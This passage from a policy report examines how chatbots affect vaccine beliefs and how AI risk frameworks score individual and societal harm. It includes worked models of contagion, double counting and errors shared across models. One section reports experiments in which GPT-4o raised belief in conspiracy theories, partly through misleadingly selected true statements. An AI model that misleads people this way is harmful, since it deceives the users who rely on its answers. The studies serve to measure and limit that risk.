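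Other trials found larger benefits. Sehgal and colleagues describe a US trial in which a chatbot based on GPT-4 outperformed a CDC brochure, although parents spent much longer with the chatbot and answered the final questions in the same session. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* measured what parents did. In the first half of 2024, researchers in Shanghai and Anhui Province gave 1,294 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 access to a chatbot for two weeks, while 1,377 others got usual care. By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those in usual care, a difference of one extra girl for every 19 parents given the chatbot.

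This result is the best evidence that a chatbot can change behavior, and it is more impressive because the parents mostly had to pay for the vaccine themselves. But usual care is a weak comparison, and a good leaflet might have worked too. The chatbot may have worked partly by prompting parents to consult a health professional about the vaccine, which nearly half of those who used it did, compared with 18% of the others.

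Results for people who are already hesitant are weaker. For *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 177 adults in Hong Kong who had either avoided COVID-19 vaccines or taken them only because of a mandate. For five weeks, one group worked through lessons with a chatbot that drew out their own reasons for and against vaccination, while the other received links to government websites. The chatbot made no significant difference to hesitancy, the main outcome, but it raised people's readiness to be vaccinated by 0.52 standard deviations and their trust in the government by 0.54. Because the researchers removed a large share of extreme values before the analysis, those gains should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

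In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, 149 American students' misconceptions about flu vaccination fell by 0.56 standard deviations after they talked to ChatGPT. Their misconceptions about climate change stayed the same. The vaccine result only compares the students' answers before and after the conversation, so some of them may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

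None of these trials compared a chatbot with a doctor. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* gives a rough idea of what human advice can do. It followed 30 Romanian family doctors and 334 hesitant patients. Doctors trained to acknowledge a patient's worry before correcting it improved attitudes more than untrained doctors did. Those trained in motivational interviewing, the technique the Hong Kong chatbot imitated, got more patients to book an appointment. A doctor can also book the appointment on the spot, which may help more than any argument.

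### Conversation in the other direction

Researchers have good reason not to test whether a chatbot can talk parents out of a vaccine, so the nearest evidence comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In one experiment with 814 people, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. On average, true arguments had no clear advantage over false ones.

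This result is worrying for vaccines because people who are unsure resemble KFF's "malleable middle". The effect was easy to reverse with a second conversation that corrected the false statements immediately afterwards, although nobody arranges such conversations in real life. After the correction, people believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and barely reduced its ability to debunk. Most of the remaining rise came from true statements that the model had selected to mislead, much like the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death. A safeguard that checks each sentence for accuracy would therefore miss some of the harm. Safeguards also vary considerably between models, and some did little to stop this kind of request.

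A later experiment in the same series asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Debunking the theory cut the share who would post in its favor by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by at most nine points. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. That could limit how far a chatbot's false claims spread, but a parent who believes one can still skip a vaccination without posting about it.

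*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on political opinions in Britain remained a month later. In the HPV trial, much less of the effect remained after 45 days, perhaps because a political opinion takes no effort to keep.

### AI-made health claims in circulation

Trials show what models could do to beliefs, and fact-checkers' records give some idea of what people are making with them. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) collects 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 on content that AI had, or might have, produced. Health and medicine came up in 10 of them (8.9%) and politics in 71. The health case it describes most fully is a video that used a fake version of a real public health expert to sell menopause supplements.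 The motive was money, and the video was not about vaccines.

Content with suspected or confirmed AI involvement made up 24% of all Full Fact's checks in the period, up from 8% a year earlier. That implies about 470 checks in total, so AI-made health claims were about 2% of what the charity investigated. The increase may partly reflect greater interest in AI among fact-checkers, who choose what to check.

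Identifying AI-made content involves a lot of judgment. The most common evidence in Full Fact's 112 cases was a visible glitch, such as a soldier with three hands. Fact-checkers found glitches in 68 cases. In 63 cases something clashed with known facts, as when images of Nicolás Maduro in American custody showed him in the wrong clothes. Watermarks are stronger evidence, but only 36 items had one. For 13 of these, the only sign was SynthID, an invisible mark that Google's tools add. Full Fact stated outright in 33 cases that AI was involved, and in another 13 it called this almost certain, or nearly so. In the remaining 66 it was less sure or did not assess the likelihood.

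All 112 items were videos or images, and only two featured text from a chatbot. This greatly limits what the collection can show about vaccine rumors, which often spread as plain text. Text lacks the visual flaws, such as malformed hands, that can reveal an AI-generated image, so an anti-vaccine post written by a model looks like one written by a person. The small number of health items could therefore mean that there is little AI-made vaccine disinformation, or that there is a lot that nobody can identify. The collection also provides little evidence about errors in private chatbot conversations, which fact-checkers rarely see.

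Using a harm model explained in a later section, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of the items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim. One fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had 1.8 million views, but the comments were full of people calling it fake.

### What AI adds

False claims about vaccines were plentiful long before chatbots. One argument from the wider school of thought that misinformation has limited effects is that producing more of these claims will change little. People have limited attention, and those who want anti-vaccine material can already find more than they could read. If a social media feed has room for one vaccine rumor a day, it hardly matters whether the platform picks it from a thousand rumors or ten thousand. The Facebook data support this view, since a story's reach mattered far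 more than whether it was false. So does the British collection, where more than half of the items with at least a million views had little potential for harm.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the extra rumors are no more effective than the old ones. In the Facebook experiments, some false headlines did far more damage than others. Someone who can produce ten thousand versions of a rumor for almost nothing can post them all, see which ones spread, and make more like those. Even a feed with room for only one rumor a day would then show a more effective one. Nobody has measured whether this is happening with vaccine rumors.

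Language models can also help correct false vaccine claims at low cost. *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets* (2025) compared replies that two people and several models wrote to 40 anti-vaccine tweets. Even models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop often beat the humans on factual accuracy and structure. The humans had only average expertise, and the study did not test whether either kind of reply changed anyone's mind. Still, a health department could use models to answer far more rumors than its staff could by hand, though it would compete for the same limited public attention as the people spreading them.

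Commentators tend to fear personal tailoring most, but the evidence that it makes AI more persuasive is mixed. In the political experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. But a conversation also holds people's attention for longer and gives them more information, so tailoring may not explain the whole difference. In the HPV trial, the chatbot knew each parent's main objection, yet a standard leaflet did just as well. Tailoring may help most with people who have an unusual worry that no leaflet covers.

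The argument about limited attention applies much less to a chatbot's own mistakes. A rumor on Facebook has to compete for attention, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to someone who asked for it and is probably about to make a decision. If the model is wrong about a new vaccine, everyone who asks a similar question may get the same wrong answer. Doctors also make mistakes, but a thousand doctors are unlikely to make the same one in the same week. A later section works out how such shared errors affect the expected harm.

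A shared error is also easier to fix, because a developer who corrects the model fixes the error for every user at once, which nobody can do for a rumor. The developer has to learn of the error first, though. Researchers could count the views of the *Tribune* headline, but chatbot conversations are private, and a wrong answer about a vaccine could reach many people before anyone outside the company noticed.

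## How AI risk frameworks grade individual and societal harm

A developer deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough to answer vaccine questions has to weigh illness among its users against an outbreak among people who never used it. Researchers and lawmakers have devised several schemes for grading such harms. These schemes measure such different things that the same false claim can be rated grave under one and negligible under another.

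Raman and colleagues wrote the Berkeley report, the source of the vaccine example, for developers and regulators who set limits on AI models. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organization, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) for regulators deciding which uses of AI deserve their attention. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of harm using records of past incidents, while Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged false claims one at a time. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews the academic literature, starting from the legal definition of "systemic" risk in the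 European Union's AI Act.

| Framework | Unit of harm | Is societal harm separate? | Spread and reversibility | Can one harm raise the score of another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues | Deaths, money, rights and other losses, on graded scales | In scope, but with no score of its own | Both count | Yes in principle, but there is no formula |
| SCSP | Ratings from 1 to 5 for each specific harm | Partly, in a category for damage to society | Spread counts as scope, and recovery as part of duration | Intended, but missing from the formula |
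| Vei and colleagues | The group harmed, by rank | The general public is the top group | Neither | No |
| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | The possible consequences of one false claim | Yes, users record who could be affected | Audience size counts, and sometimes duration | Yes, for similar claims repeated over time |
| Saeri and colleagues | Five levels of severity, each with a probability | No, all areas of harm share one scale | No separate rating for either | No, experts rated each risk alone |
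| EU AI Act | "Significant" effects, with no number | It is the only kind covered | Spread counts | Chain reactions are mentioned |

### Producing a falsehood and doing harm with it

Raman and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a bad outcome combined with its severity. For misinformation, they split the likelihood into the chance that a model produces something false and the chance that the falsehood does damage. A rate of false output that is harmless when a model helps a novelist would be dangerous in legal work or on a social media platform.

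Raman and colleagues trace a model's false statements to three weaknesses. It may hallucinate, producing fluent text with no basis in fact. It may tell users what they seem to want to hear. Or it may fail to correct a false premise, and they cite a test in which GPT-3, an early language model, agreed with incorrect statements between 4.8% and 26% of the time. Developers can measure these weaknesses with factual tests. Raman and colleagues also want developers to check a model's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time, so it could warn users when it is unsure about a vaccine. But calibration can fail on questions unlike those in the training data, and a new pandemic vaccine would raise many of them.

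Severity depends mostly on what people use the model for, and irreversible harm counts as worse than reversible harm. The harm from vaccine misinformation can become irreversible over time. A person who refuses a vaccine in March can still get it in April, provided they don't catch the disease in between. The faster the disease is spreading, the less time there is to correct the misinformation.

Raman and colleagues point to the Breakout Scale, which OpenAI uses for covert influence campaigns, as a way to measure reach. It has six categories, from a claim that stays within one community on one platform to one that triggers a policy response. They also consider how fast a claim could spread, which a developer might estimate from the number of active users on a platform. The Breakout Scale suits rumors better than chatbots, because a model could give the same wrong answer in a million private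 conversations without the claim spreading between communities or platforms. The scale also measures only the spread of the claim, so the spread of disease between people has to be counted as part of severity.

The limits depend on the field of use. A model that is often wrong about house plants does little harm, but the same error rate in health care could do serious harm. Raman and colleagues recommend keeping a model out of sensitive uses when its uncertainty and the estimated risk are both high. They cite 95% reliability with 95% confidence as an example of a standard for health care.

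A tester could meet that standard by asking 59 independent questions and getting every answer right. A model that is right exactly 95% of the time would do this in only about 5% of attempts (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048), so a perfect run is good evidence that the true rate is higher. The best models that Chen and colleagues tested got 10% of vaccine questions wrong and would fail. They got only 4% or 5% of the questions about myths wrong, which is close to the 5% limit. How close a model comes to passing therefore depends on whether "vaccine advice" includes dosing schedules.

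Even a model that just met the standard would give 50,000 wrong answers to a million questions. Raman and colleagues also mention a much stricter US Food and Drug Administration rule for emergency injectors. They describe it inconsistently, as 99.99% reliability, which allows one failure in 10,000, and as one failure in 100,000. At the stricter rate, a model would give ten wrong answers to a million questions.

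Limits that vary by field are also hard to apply to a general chatbot, which may answer questions about gardening and vaccines in the same conversation. The developer would have to recognize health questions and hold those answers to a higher standard. That is feasible, but it would govern only how a product behaves, while most thresholds are meant to determine whether a company may release the underlying model.

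Raman and colleagues propose numerical thresholds for weapons. Under one of their tests, a model presents an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, say from 10% to 35%. Researchers can estimate this by giving some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then asking experts to grade the resulting attack plans. For misinformation, the report gives only a template with no numbers filled in, in which people misusing a model increase the reach of false claims by "x%" and push engagement past "y%".

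Filling in x and y wouldn't be enough, because reach and engagement measure attention rather than belief. The fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage got plenty of attention, but few people believed it. A closer parallel to the weapons test would be a trial that compares people who ask a chatbot about a vaccine with people who use a search engine or read a leaflet, and counts how many in each group get vaccinated. The trial would probably be ethical, since nobody would instruct the chatbot to mislead.

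Raman and colleagues want thresholds to account for small harms that compound, and their definition of intolerable risk includes cascading and secondary failures, but they don't explain how to combine the harms. They write that no benefit can justify a truly intolerable risk, although regulators may weigh benefits against lesser risks. This matters for vaccines because the same chatbot may mislead some parents and reassure others. If its risks passed the threshold, regulators could not weigh against them benefits such as the extra vaccinations and bookings in the Chinese trial of an HPV chatbot.

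### Ratings from 1 to 5

SCSP takes the opposite approach and has regulators score benefits alongside harms. For each harm they rate four aspects of severity and four of likelihood from 1 to 5. Severity covers scale (how acute the harm is), scope (how widely people feel it), disproportionality (whether it falls on some groups more than others) and duration. Likelihood covers probability, frequency, how hard the problem is to detect in time, and how little choice people have about being exposed. Each set of four ratings is added up and divided by its maximum of 20, and then

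magnitude = (severity total / 20) × (likelihood total / 20)

The ratings below are invented to show how contagion would enter the calculation. The first column covers only the users of a chatbot that gives false vaccine advice. The second adds the people they might infect.

| Rating | Users only | Users and the people they infect |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 5 | 5 |
| Scope | 2 | 5 |
| Disproportionality | 3 | 3 |
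| Duration | 4 | 4 |
| Severity | 14/20 = 0.70 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Probability | 2 | 2 |
| Frequency | 3 | 3 |
| Lack of detectability | 4 | 4 |
| Lack of choice | 1 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 10/20 = 0.50 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Magnitude | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Contagion raises the score by 70%, partly because bystanders cannot opt out, which the lack-of-choice rating measures and a count of infections would not. But the highest rating for scope adds only 0.2 more to severity than the lowest, so the score barely reflects whether the harm has spread to a town or to a continent.

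SCSP warns that the ratings are only relative, so a 4 is not exactly twice as bad as a 2. The formula still adds and multiplies them as if they were exact. That may do no harm when a regulator uses the scores for their main purpose, sorting a long list of AI uses, but a score of 0.60 shouldn't be read as 70% more harm than 0.35.

Combining harms creates a bigger problem. SCSP lists misinformation under "manipulation" and death and injury under physical harm, so a false claim about a vaccine and the illness it leads to are recorded separately, with nothing to connect them. One suggested method is to average the scores within each category. If the physical category contains one harm with a magnitude of 0.60 and a regulator discovers a second of 0.20, the average drops to 0.40. The system then appears safer, even though the regulator has found an additional harm.

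SCSP also allows a weighted sum, which avoids this. A health regulator could give physical injury a larger weight than a banking regulator would. Neither the average nor the sum contains a term for interactions between harms, although SCSP says that working with whole categories accounts for them. Regulators would have to notice an interaction themselves and change a rating. They must also choose their own cut-offs, which SCSP calls X, Y and Z.

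### Ranking the people harmed

Vei and colleagues doubt that anyone can put reliable numbers on severity, so they rank the groups that suffer it. Their data consist of 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. In their illustrative ranking of nine groups, artists are at the bottom with rank 1. Users have rank 6, vulnerable groups 7, government 8 and the general public 9. For each type of harm they work out what share of the annotations concerned each group. They define the score as the area under a curve, but with nine groups it reduces to

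score = (average rank − 0.5) / 9

A type of harm that affected only users would have an average rank of 5.5 out of 9, for a score of 0.61. If half the annotations concerned users and half the general public, the average rank would be 7 and the score 0.78. Harm that spreads from users to bystanders therefore scores higher, as the Berkeley example requires.

But the score depends only on the mix of victims, so one incident scores the same as a thousand with the same mix. It also leaves out how badly anyone was hurt, so a false claim that mildly confuses the general public would outrank one that kills a user. In the real data, political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, ahead of physical harm at 0.73.

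Vei and colleagues tested whether the ranking of groups mattered. When they swapped neighboring groups at random, up to five times, the order of the harm types hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.97 or more). When they allowed any ranking at all, the score for physical harm could range from 0.13 to 0.86. The method is therefore robust to small disagreements about whose suffering matters most, but not to large ones. Averaging the ranks also treats every step between groups as equal, although they present the method as relying on order alone.

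Incident records can also omit societal harm before anyone calculates a score. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclose, uses categories that include individuals, groups and society, but its coders record only the subject "most directly harmed". If a chatbot talked a father out of vaccinating his son, and the son then infected half a classroom, the coders would presumably record the son as an individual and leave out his classmates.

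A total of the harm to every person would include the harm to the classmates. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that adding harms this way assumes one person's harm can be compared with another's.

### Judging one claim at a time

Cunliffe-Jones developed his model over four years, partly from 250 examples of false information, and fact-checkers at Full Fact then applied it to the 112 AI-related items described in the last section. They had to establish three things about each claim:

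1. It creates a substantively false understanding, and not just a slightly inaccurate one.
2. Enough people believe it to cause a particular consequence.
3. Those people have the means and the motivation to act on it, now or after hearing similar claims repeatedly.

The fact-checkers considered 14 points of evidence, including the audience, how credible the claim was and whether it fit a wider conspiracy theory. They also needed earlier research showing that similar claims had caused similar effects in similar circumstances.

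This framework matches the causal chain in the vaccine example more closely than the others do, because it treats belief and action as separate steps. It can also cover some accurate material, since a claim counts as substantively false if its true parts are distorted or out of context. That might include the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death.

Of the 112 items, 46 had the potential to cause or contribute to specific harm. The other 66 did not, because too few people believed the claim (24), the topic didn't matter (19), the claim was only slightly inaccurate (17), or the believers lacked the means or motive to act (6).

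Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues then recorded who could be affected by each item, and some items had more than one possible outcome. One outcome would have fallen on a specific person, eight on individuals in general, ten on a particular community, and 39 on a large part of society or all of it. Most of these outcomes were societal, mainly because most of the items were about politics and could affect social attitudes. The models of COVID-19 deaths, by contrast, counted mostly individual harm.

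The rule about earlier research would work well for a claim that a vaccine causes autism, since the MMR scare is a precedent. It could fail in the first weeks of a pandemic, when a new kind of rumor about a new kind of vaccine has no precedent. The judgments are also difficult. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studied the model warned that users might reach inconsistent findings, so Full Fact added a review stage. The model also doesn't produce a total, so it can help a fact-checker choose what to investigate but not decide whether 46 harmful items are too many.

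### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered the next five years and divided their probability for each risk among five levels of severity. "False information" meant AI systems inadvertently generating or spreading falsehoods, as in the Berkeley case study, and deliberate disinformation was a separate risk.

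False information had an average severity of 3.44 out of 5, assuming organizations and governments carried on as they were. That ranked it fifth of the 24 risks, just behind dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, all at 3.49. The experts gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%), compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they put the chance for false information below 10%.

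Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. False information, at 12.8%, would just exceed that threshold. But the definition of catastrophe was very broad and included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and intangible damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert worried about elections and one worried about vaccines could give the same rating for different reasons. The 12.8% is therefore not the chance that false health advice from AI will kill a million people, which nobody in the study estimated.

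The scale is more useful than the experts' probabilities for measuring the harm from vaccine misinformation. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm covered up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. The 45,000 American deaths and $2 billion in hospital costs that Higgins and colleagues attributed to misinformation in 2021 both fall in the severe range, as do the 232,000 deaths that Jia and colleagues linked to people being unvaccinated for any reason. To reach the top level, misinformation would have had to kill 22 times as many Americans as Higgins and colleagues estimated.

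Converting the deaths into money changes the grade. At the usual value of $10 million per life, 45,000 deaths amount to $450 billion, more than four times the dollar threshold for catastrophe. The death and dollar thresholds for catastrophe match only if a life is worth $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent across types of harm, and they meant the dollar figures for financial losses only. Still, anyone who borrows the scale has to decide whether to convert deaths into dollars, because that choice can determine the grade. The published levels also assign no grade to losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

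The experts rated each risk separately, so their answers don't cover how the risks might compound. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the probabilities together, since one catastrophe may make another more likely.

### Harm that no individual can prove

Uuk and colleagues draw on Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who argued in 2021 that harm to society often builds up through repetition. Each instance may be too small to notice, and rules built around individual victims miss the total. Uuk and colleagues also cite subtle political manipulation that changes an election without violating any one person's rights.

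The worked example on epidemic theory shows how this could happen with a vaccine. Of the 7,150 vaccinated residents infected after the refusals, 1,490 (21%) would otherwise have escaped infection. If all 7,150 sued, each could show only about a one-in-five chance that the refusals caused their infection. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that their version is more likely than not, so all of them would lose, including the 1,490 who were infected because of the refusals.

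*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) finds a similar gap in AI rules. The enacted and proposed enforcement provisions in its collection address individual offenders, creators and developers. For example, a North Carolina law makes it a felony to create AI-generated sexual images of identifiable minors, and someone depicted in a realistic private image made with AI can sue. Diffuse harms are treated more vaguely, as in an official recommendation on public benefits that warns AI could undermine eligibility decisions but identifies no victim or wrongdoer.

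The EU AI Act covers diffuse harm. As Uuk and colleagues quote it, the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable effects on areas such as public health or society as a whole. An explanatory passage mentions false content and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The definition does not require an identified victim or set a minimum number of deaths or euros lost.

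Vaccine misinformation fits parts of this definition, since an outbreak affects public health, but other parts fit less well. The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which refers to the businesses and products built on a model. A faulty model used in a hundred health apps would qualify, but contagion from one person to another is a different kind of spread. The definition also concerns high-impact capabilities, and a wrong answer about a dose is a failure rather than a capability of that kind. A regulator could answer that the explanatory passage lists reliability among the factors that influence systemic risk.

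Uuk and colleagues derived 13 categories of systemic risk from 86 academic papers. The categories include democracy, the economy, the environment and information, but not public health. A vaccine falsehood would go under information, where the usual concern is what people know and whom they trust. The list has no separate category for the resulting deaths.

### Why developers left misinformation out of the top tier

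Raman and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks that OpenAI published in 2023 and Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2024. All three covered weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously, and some also covered persuasion and, to a lesser extent, deception. A model that deliberately talked people out of a vaccine might have counted under persuasion, but one that was simply wrong about the vaccine fitted none of these categories. The developers mostly set their thresholds by capability, meaning what a model can help someone do, instead of estimating how many people would be harmed.

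There are good reasons for this, and Raman and colleagues give several, although they want broader thresholds. A developer can test before release whether a model helps people plan an attack, but the damage from a false answer depends on who reads it and what they do next. More than 80% of the misinformation risks in a repository kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology arise after a model is in use. Halting development would be an odd response to hallucinations, which some researchers consider inevitable in language models. Journalists and fact-checkers also offer some protection against false claims, though it may be inadequate.

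The size of the harm is another reason to keep vaccine misinformation out of the tier meant for events that could kill millions. Even if Higgins and colleagues' estimate of 45,000 deaths is right, it covers misinformation from every source in the country, and one company's model would be responsible for a fraction of those deaths. The tier would lose its purpose if it also included every error that might contribute to thousands of deaths.

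Raman and colleagues counter that focusing on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities distracts from damage that existing models can already do. They also reject the excuse that false claims were already plentiful. If developers compare each new model only with those already available, ten successive models could each give one more wrong answer in a hundred than the last. Each would look acceptable, but the tenth would give ten more wrong answers in a hundred than the model before the first.

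Responsibility matters as well as the number of deaths. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks by Critch and Russell, classifies harms by what an AI system's creators expected and intended. Misinformation is one of its examples of "willful indifference", in which creators knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. On this view, a model's first wrong answer about a new vaccine may be an honest mistake by its developer, but knowingly leaving it uncorrected is a different kind of act, even if the same number of people are harmed.

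Experts in the Delphi study considered users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and general-purpose developers and governments the most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this, because developers bear the cost of precautions while other people bear most of the harm. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the limit on risk. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set it.

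Raman and colleagues accept that crossing some thresholds should only trigger stronger precautions, and they expect misinformation to call for restrictions on a model's use more often than a halt to its development. For questions about a pandemic vaccine, a developer might have to send users to current medical guidance, or suspend answers on a topic until it has fixed an error. A company could accept such an obligation without agreeing that a wrong answer about a vaccine belongs in the same tier as help with a biological weapon.

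## Scoring the vaccine case: contagion, double counting and uncertainty

Raman and colleagues leave open how to combine harms that compound, but the causal chain suggests a way. A chatbot's false answer leads to a death only if someone receives it, refuses the vaccine because of it, and then dies of the disease or passes it on to someone who does. Each step depends on the one before, so an estimate of the harm multiplies them:

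deaths = N × m × b × d × M

N is the number of people the chatbot reaches with an answer about the vaccine, m is the share who get a false one, and b is the fall in vaccination among those who do. Each refusal adds d to the refuser's risk of death. The multiplier M scales up the refusers' deaths to include other people's.

| Input | Assumed value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N, people reached | 10 million | Invented |
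| m, share misinformed | 1% | Invented |
| b, fall in vaccination | 6 percentage points | The fall in firm intention that Loomba and colleagues found, treated as a fall in vaccination |
| d, added risk per refusal | 189 deaths per 100,000 | The gap between US death rates of 271 and 82, treated as entirely due to the vaccine |
| M, infection multiplier | 2.8 | The epidemic in the worked example, with deaths assumed to rise in step with infections |

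All five values are assumptions. Only b and d draw on research, and in both cases the researchers measured something slightly different.

With these values, 100,000 people get a false answer and 6,000 of them refuse the vaccine. About 11 of those who refuse die as a result. If deaths scale with infections, total deaths are about 31. The behavioral effect, b, is probably too large, since many people who stop being certain about a vaccine still take it. Cutting b tenfold, to 0.6 points, leaves 600 refusals, one direct death and three deaths in all.

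The multiplier, M = 2.8, needs two corrections. First, it was calculated as if every infection were equally deadly, but vaccinated people are less likely to die if infected. If their infections are a fifth as deadly, M falls to about 2.3. Second, the 2.8 figure comes from a town where 6% of people refused at once and so infected one another. When 6,000 refusers are scattered among ten million people, each refuser's own risk is lower, and a larger share of the harm falls on others. This correction alone raises M to 3.8. Both together give about 3.1, so 2.8 is close enough for this example, but it could be much too high or too low for other epidemics. The situations in the section on epidemic theory imply multipliers from barely above 1 to 6.4, which correspond to between 11 and 73 deaths.

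### Why separate scores don't add up

If a regulator scores individual and societal harm separately and then adds the scores, the total can be too high or too low, as the worked example shows. Of its 7,810 added infections, 2,820 were among the 6,000 refusers and 4,990 were among everyone else.

Suppose the regulator calculates the individual score from how much refusal raises each refuser's risk in the epidemic that would have happened anyway. The risk rises from 9% to 44%, which means about 2,120 extra infections. Adding the 4,990 infections among other people gives 7,110, which is 700 short of the total. The missing 700 are refusers who caught the disease because the epidemic grew while they were unprotected. Neither score counts them, because the individual score holds the epidemic constant and the societal score excludes anyone who acted on the false claim.

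The opposite mistake is to use the growth of the whole epidemic, 7,810 infections, as the societal score and then add the refusers' 2,820 infections as individual harm. This counts the refusers twice and makes the total 36% too high. In the chatbot example, someone making the same mistake would add 11 deaths to a total of 31 that already includes them, and report more than 40.

The simplest safeguard against double counting is to count people instead of adding up types of harm. Each death goes into the total once, under the person who died, and the record can list every cause that applies. If a vaccinated man catches the virus from someone who refused the vaccine and dies in an overcrowded hospital, that is one death, even though contagion and hospital strain both contributed. The same problem arises with money. A hospital bill is a separate loss from the death that follows it, but a regulator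 who has valued that life at $10 million should not add the lost wages as well, because the value of a life already covers much of what the person would have earned.

Multiplying averages can also underestimate the harm when error rates and persuasive effects are high at the same time. Suppose half the users ask in the first months of a pandemic, when the chatbot is wrong 1.8% of the time and a false answer lowers vaccination by 6 percentage points. The other half ask later, when the figures are 0.2% and 0.6 points. The average error rate is 1% and the average effect is 3.3 points, so multiplying the averages gives 3,300 refusals. The correct total is 5,460, because the chatbot makes most of its mistakes when people are easiest to persuade. It is plausible that both errors and persuasive effects would be greater in the early months of a new vaccine, so a regulator should estimate that period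 separately.

### When every user gets the same wrong answer

The illustration assumed that errors occur independently across users. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the chatbot has learned something false about the vaccine and gives every user the same false claim, and a 99% chance that no user receives it.

| | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| People given a false answer | About 100,000 | 10 million (1% chance) or none |
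| Refusals | About 6,000 | 600,000 or none |
| Direct deaths | About 11 | About 1,100 or none |
| Expected direct deaths | 11 | 11 |

If errors were independent, chance alone would nearly always leave between 4 and 20 direct deaths. If the error were shared, there would usually be no direct deaths, but sometimes a disastrous number. Real chatbots fall somewhere in between, since they get some questions wrong almost every time and others only occasionally.

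Asking a second chatbot may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine how often two models accept the same false claim. If one accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, but as many as 5% when they share as many errors as possible. For error rates p₁ and p₂ with a correlation of ρ,

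shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.25, about the average for text answers in one comparison, both models would be wrong 2.1% of the time. The weaker model would then repeat 43% of the better model's mistakes, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but had little effect on how often both were wrong.

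Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a user who takes their agreement as confirmation can be misled. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. In the legal test *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a majority vote among 15 models was right less often (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). None of this research was about vaccines, but models seem likely to share errors about a new vaccine, since every developer would train on the same scarce and changing information.

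The expected deaths in the table are equal only because the calculation makes harm proportional to the number of refusals, and contagion can break that proportionality. Suppose the ten million users are a country's whole population, 85% of them plan to be vaccinated, and the virus and vaccine are those of the worked example, so critical coverage is 83.3%. Independent errors lower coverage by 0.06 percentage points, so it stays above the critical level and each imported case leads to about one more infection than before. A shared error lowers coverage to 79%, which allows an epidemic that infects 6.7% of the population, or about 670,000 people. The shared error has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected number of infections is still 6,700.

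Hospital strain is another reason to treat the cases differently. Other US models show 15 to 21 deaths per 100 admissions. At that rate, 1,100 direct deaths would come with roughly 5,400 to 7,600 admissions, and 11 deaths with fewer than 80. Hospitals could easily absorb the smaller number, but the larger one might fill their wards and put other patients at risk.

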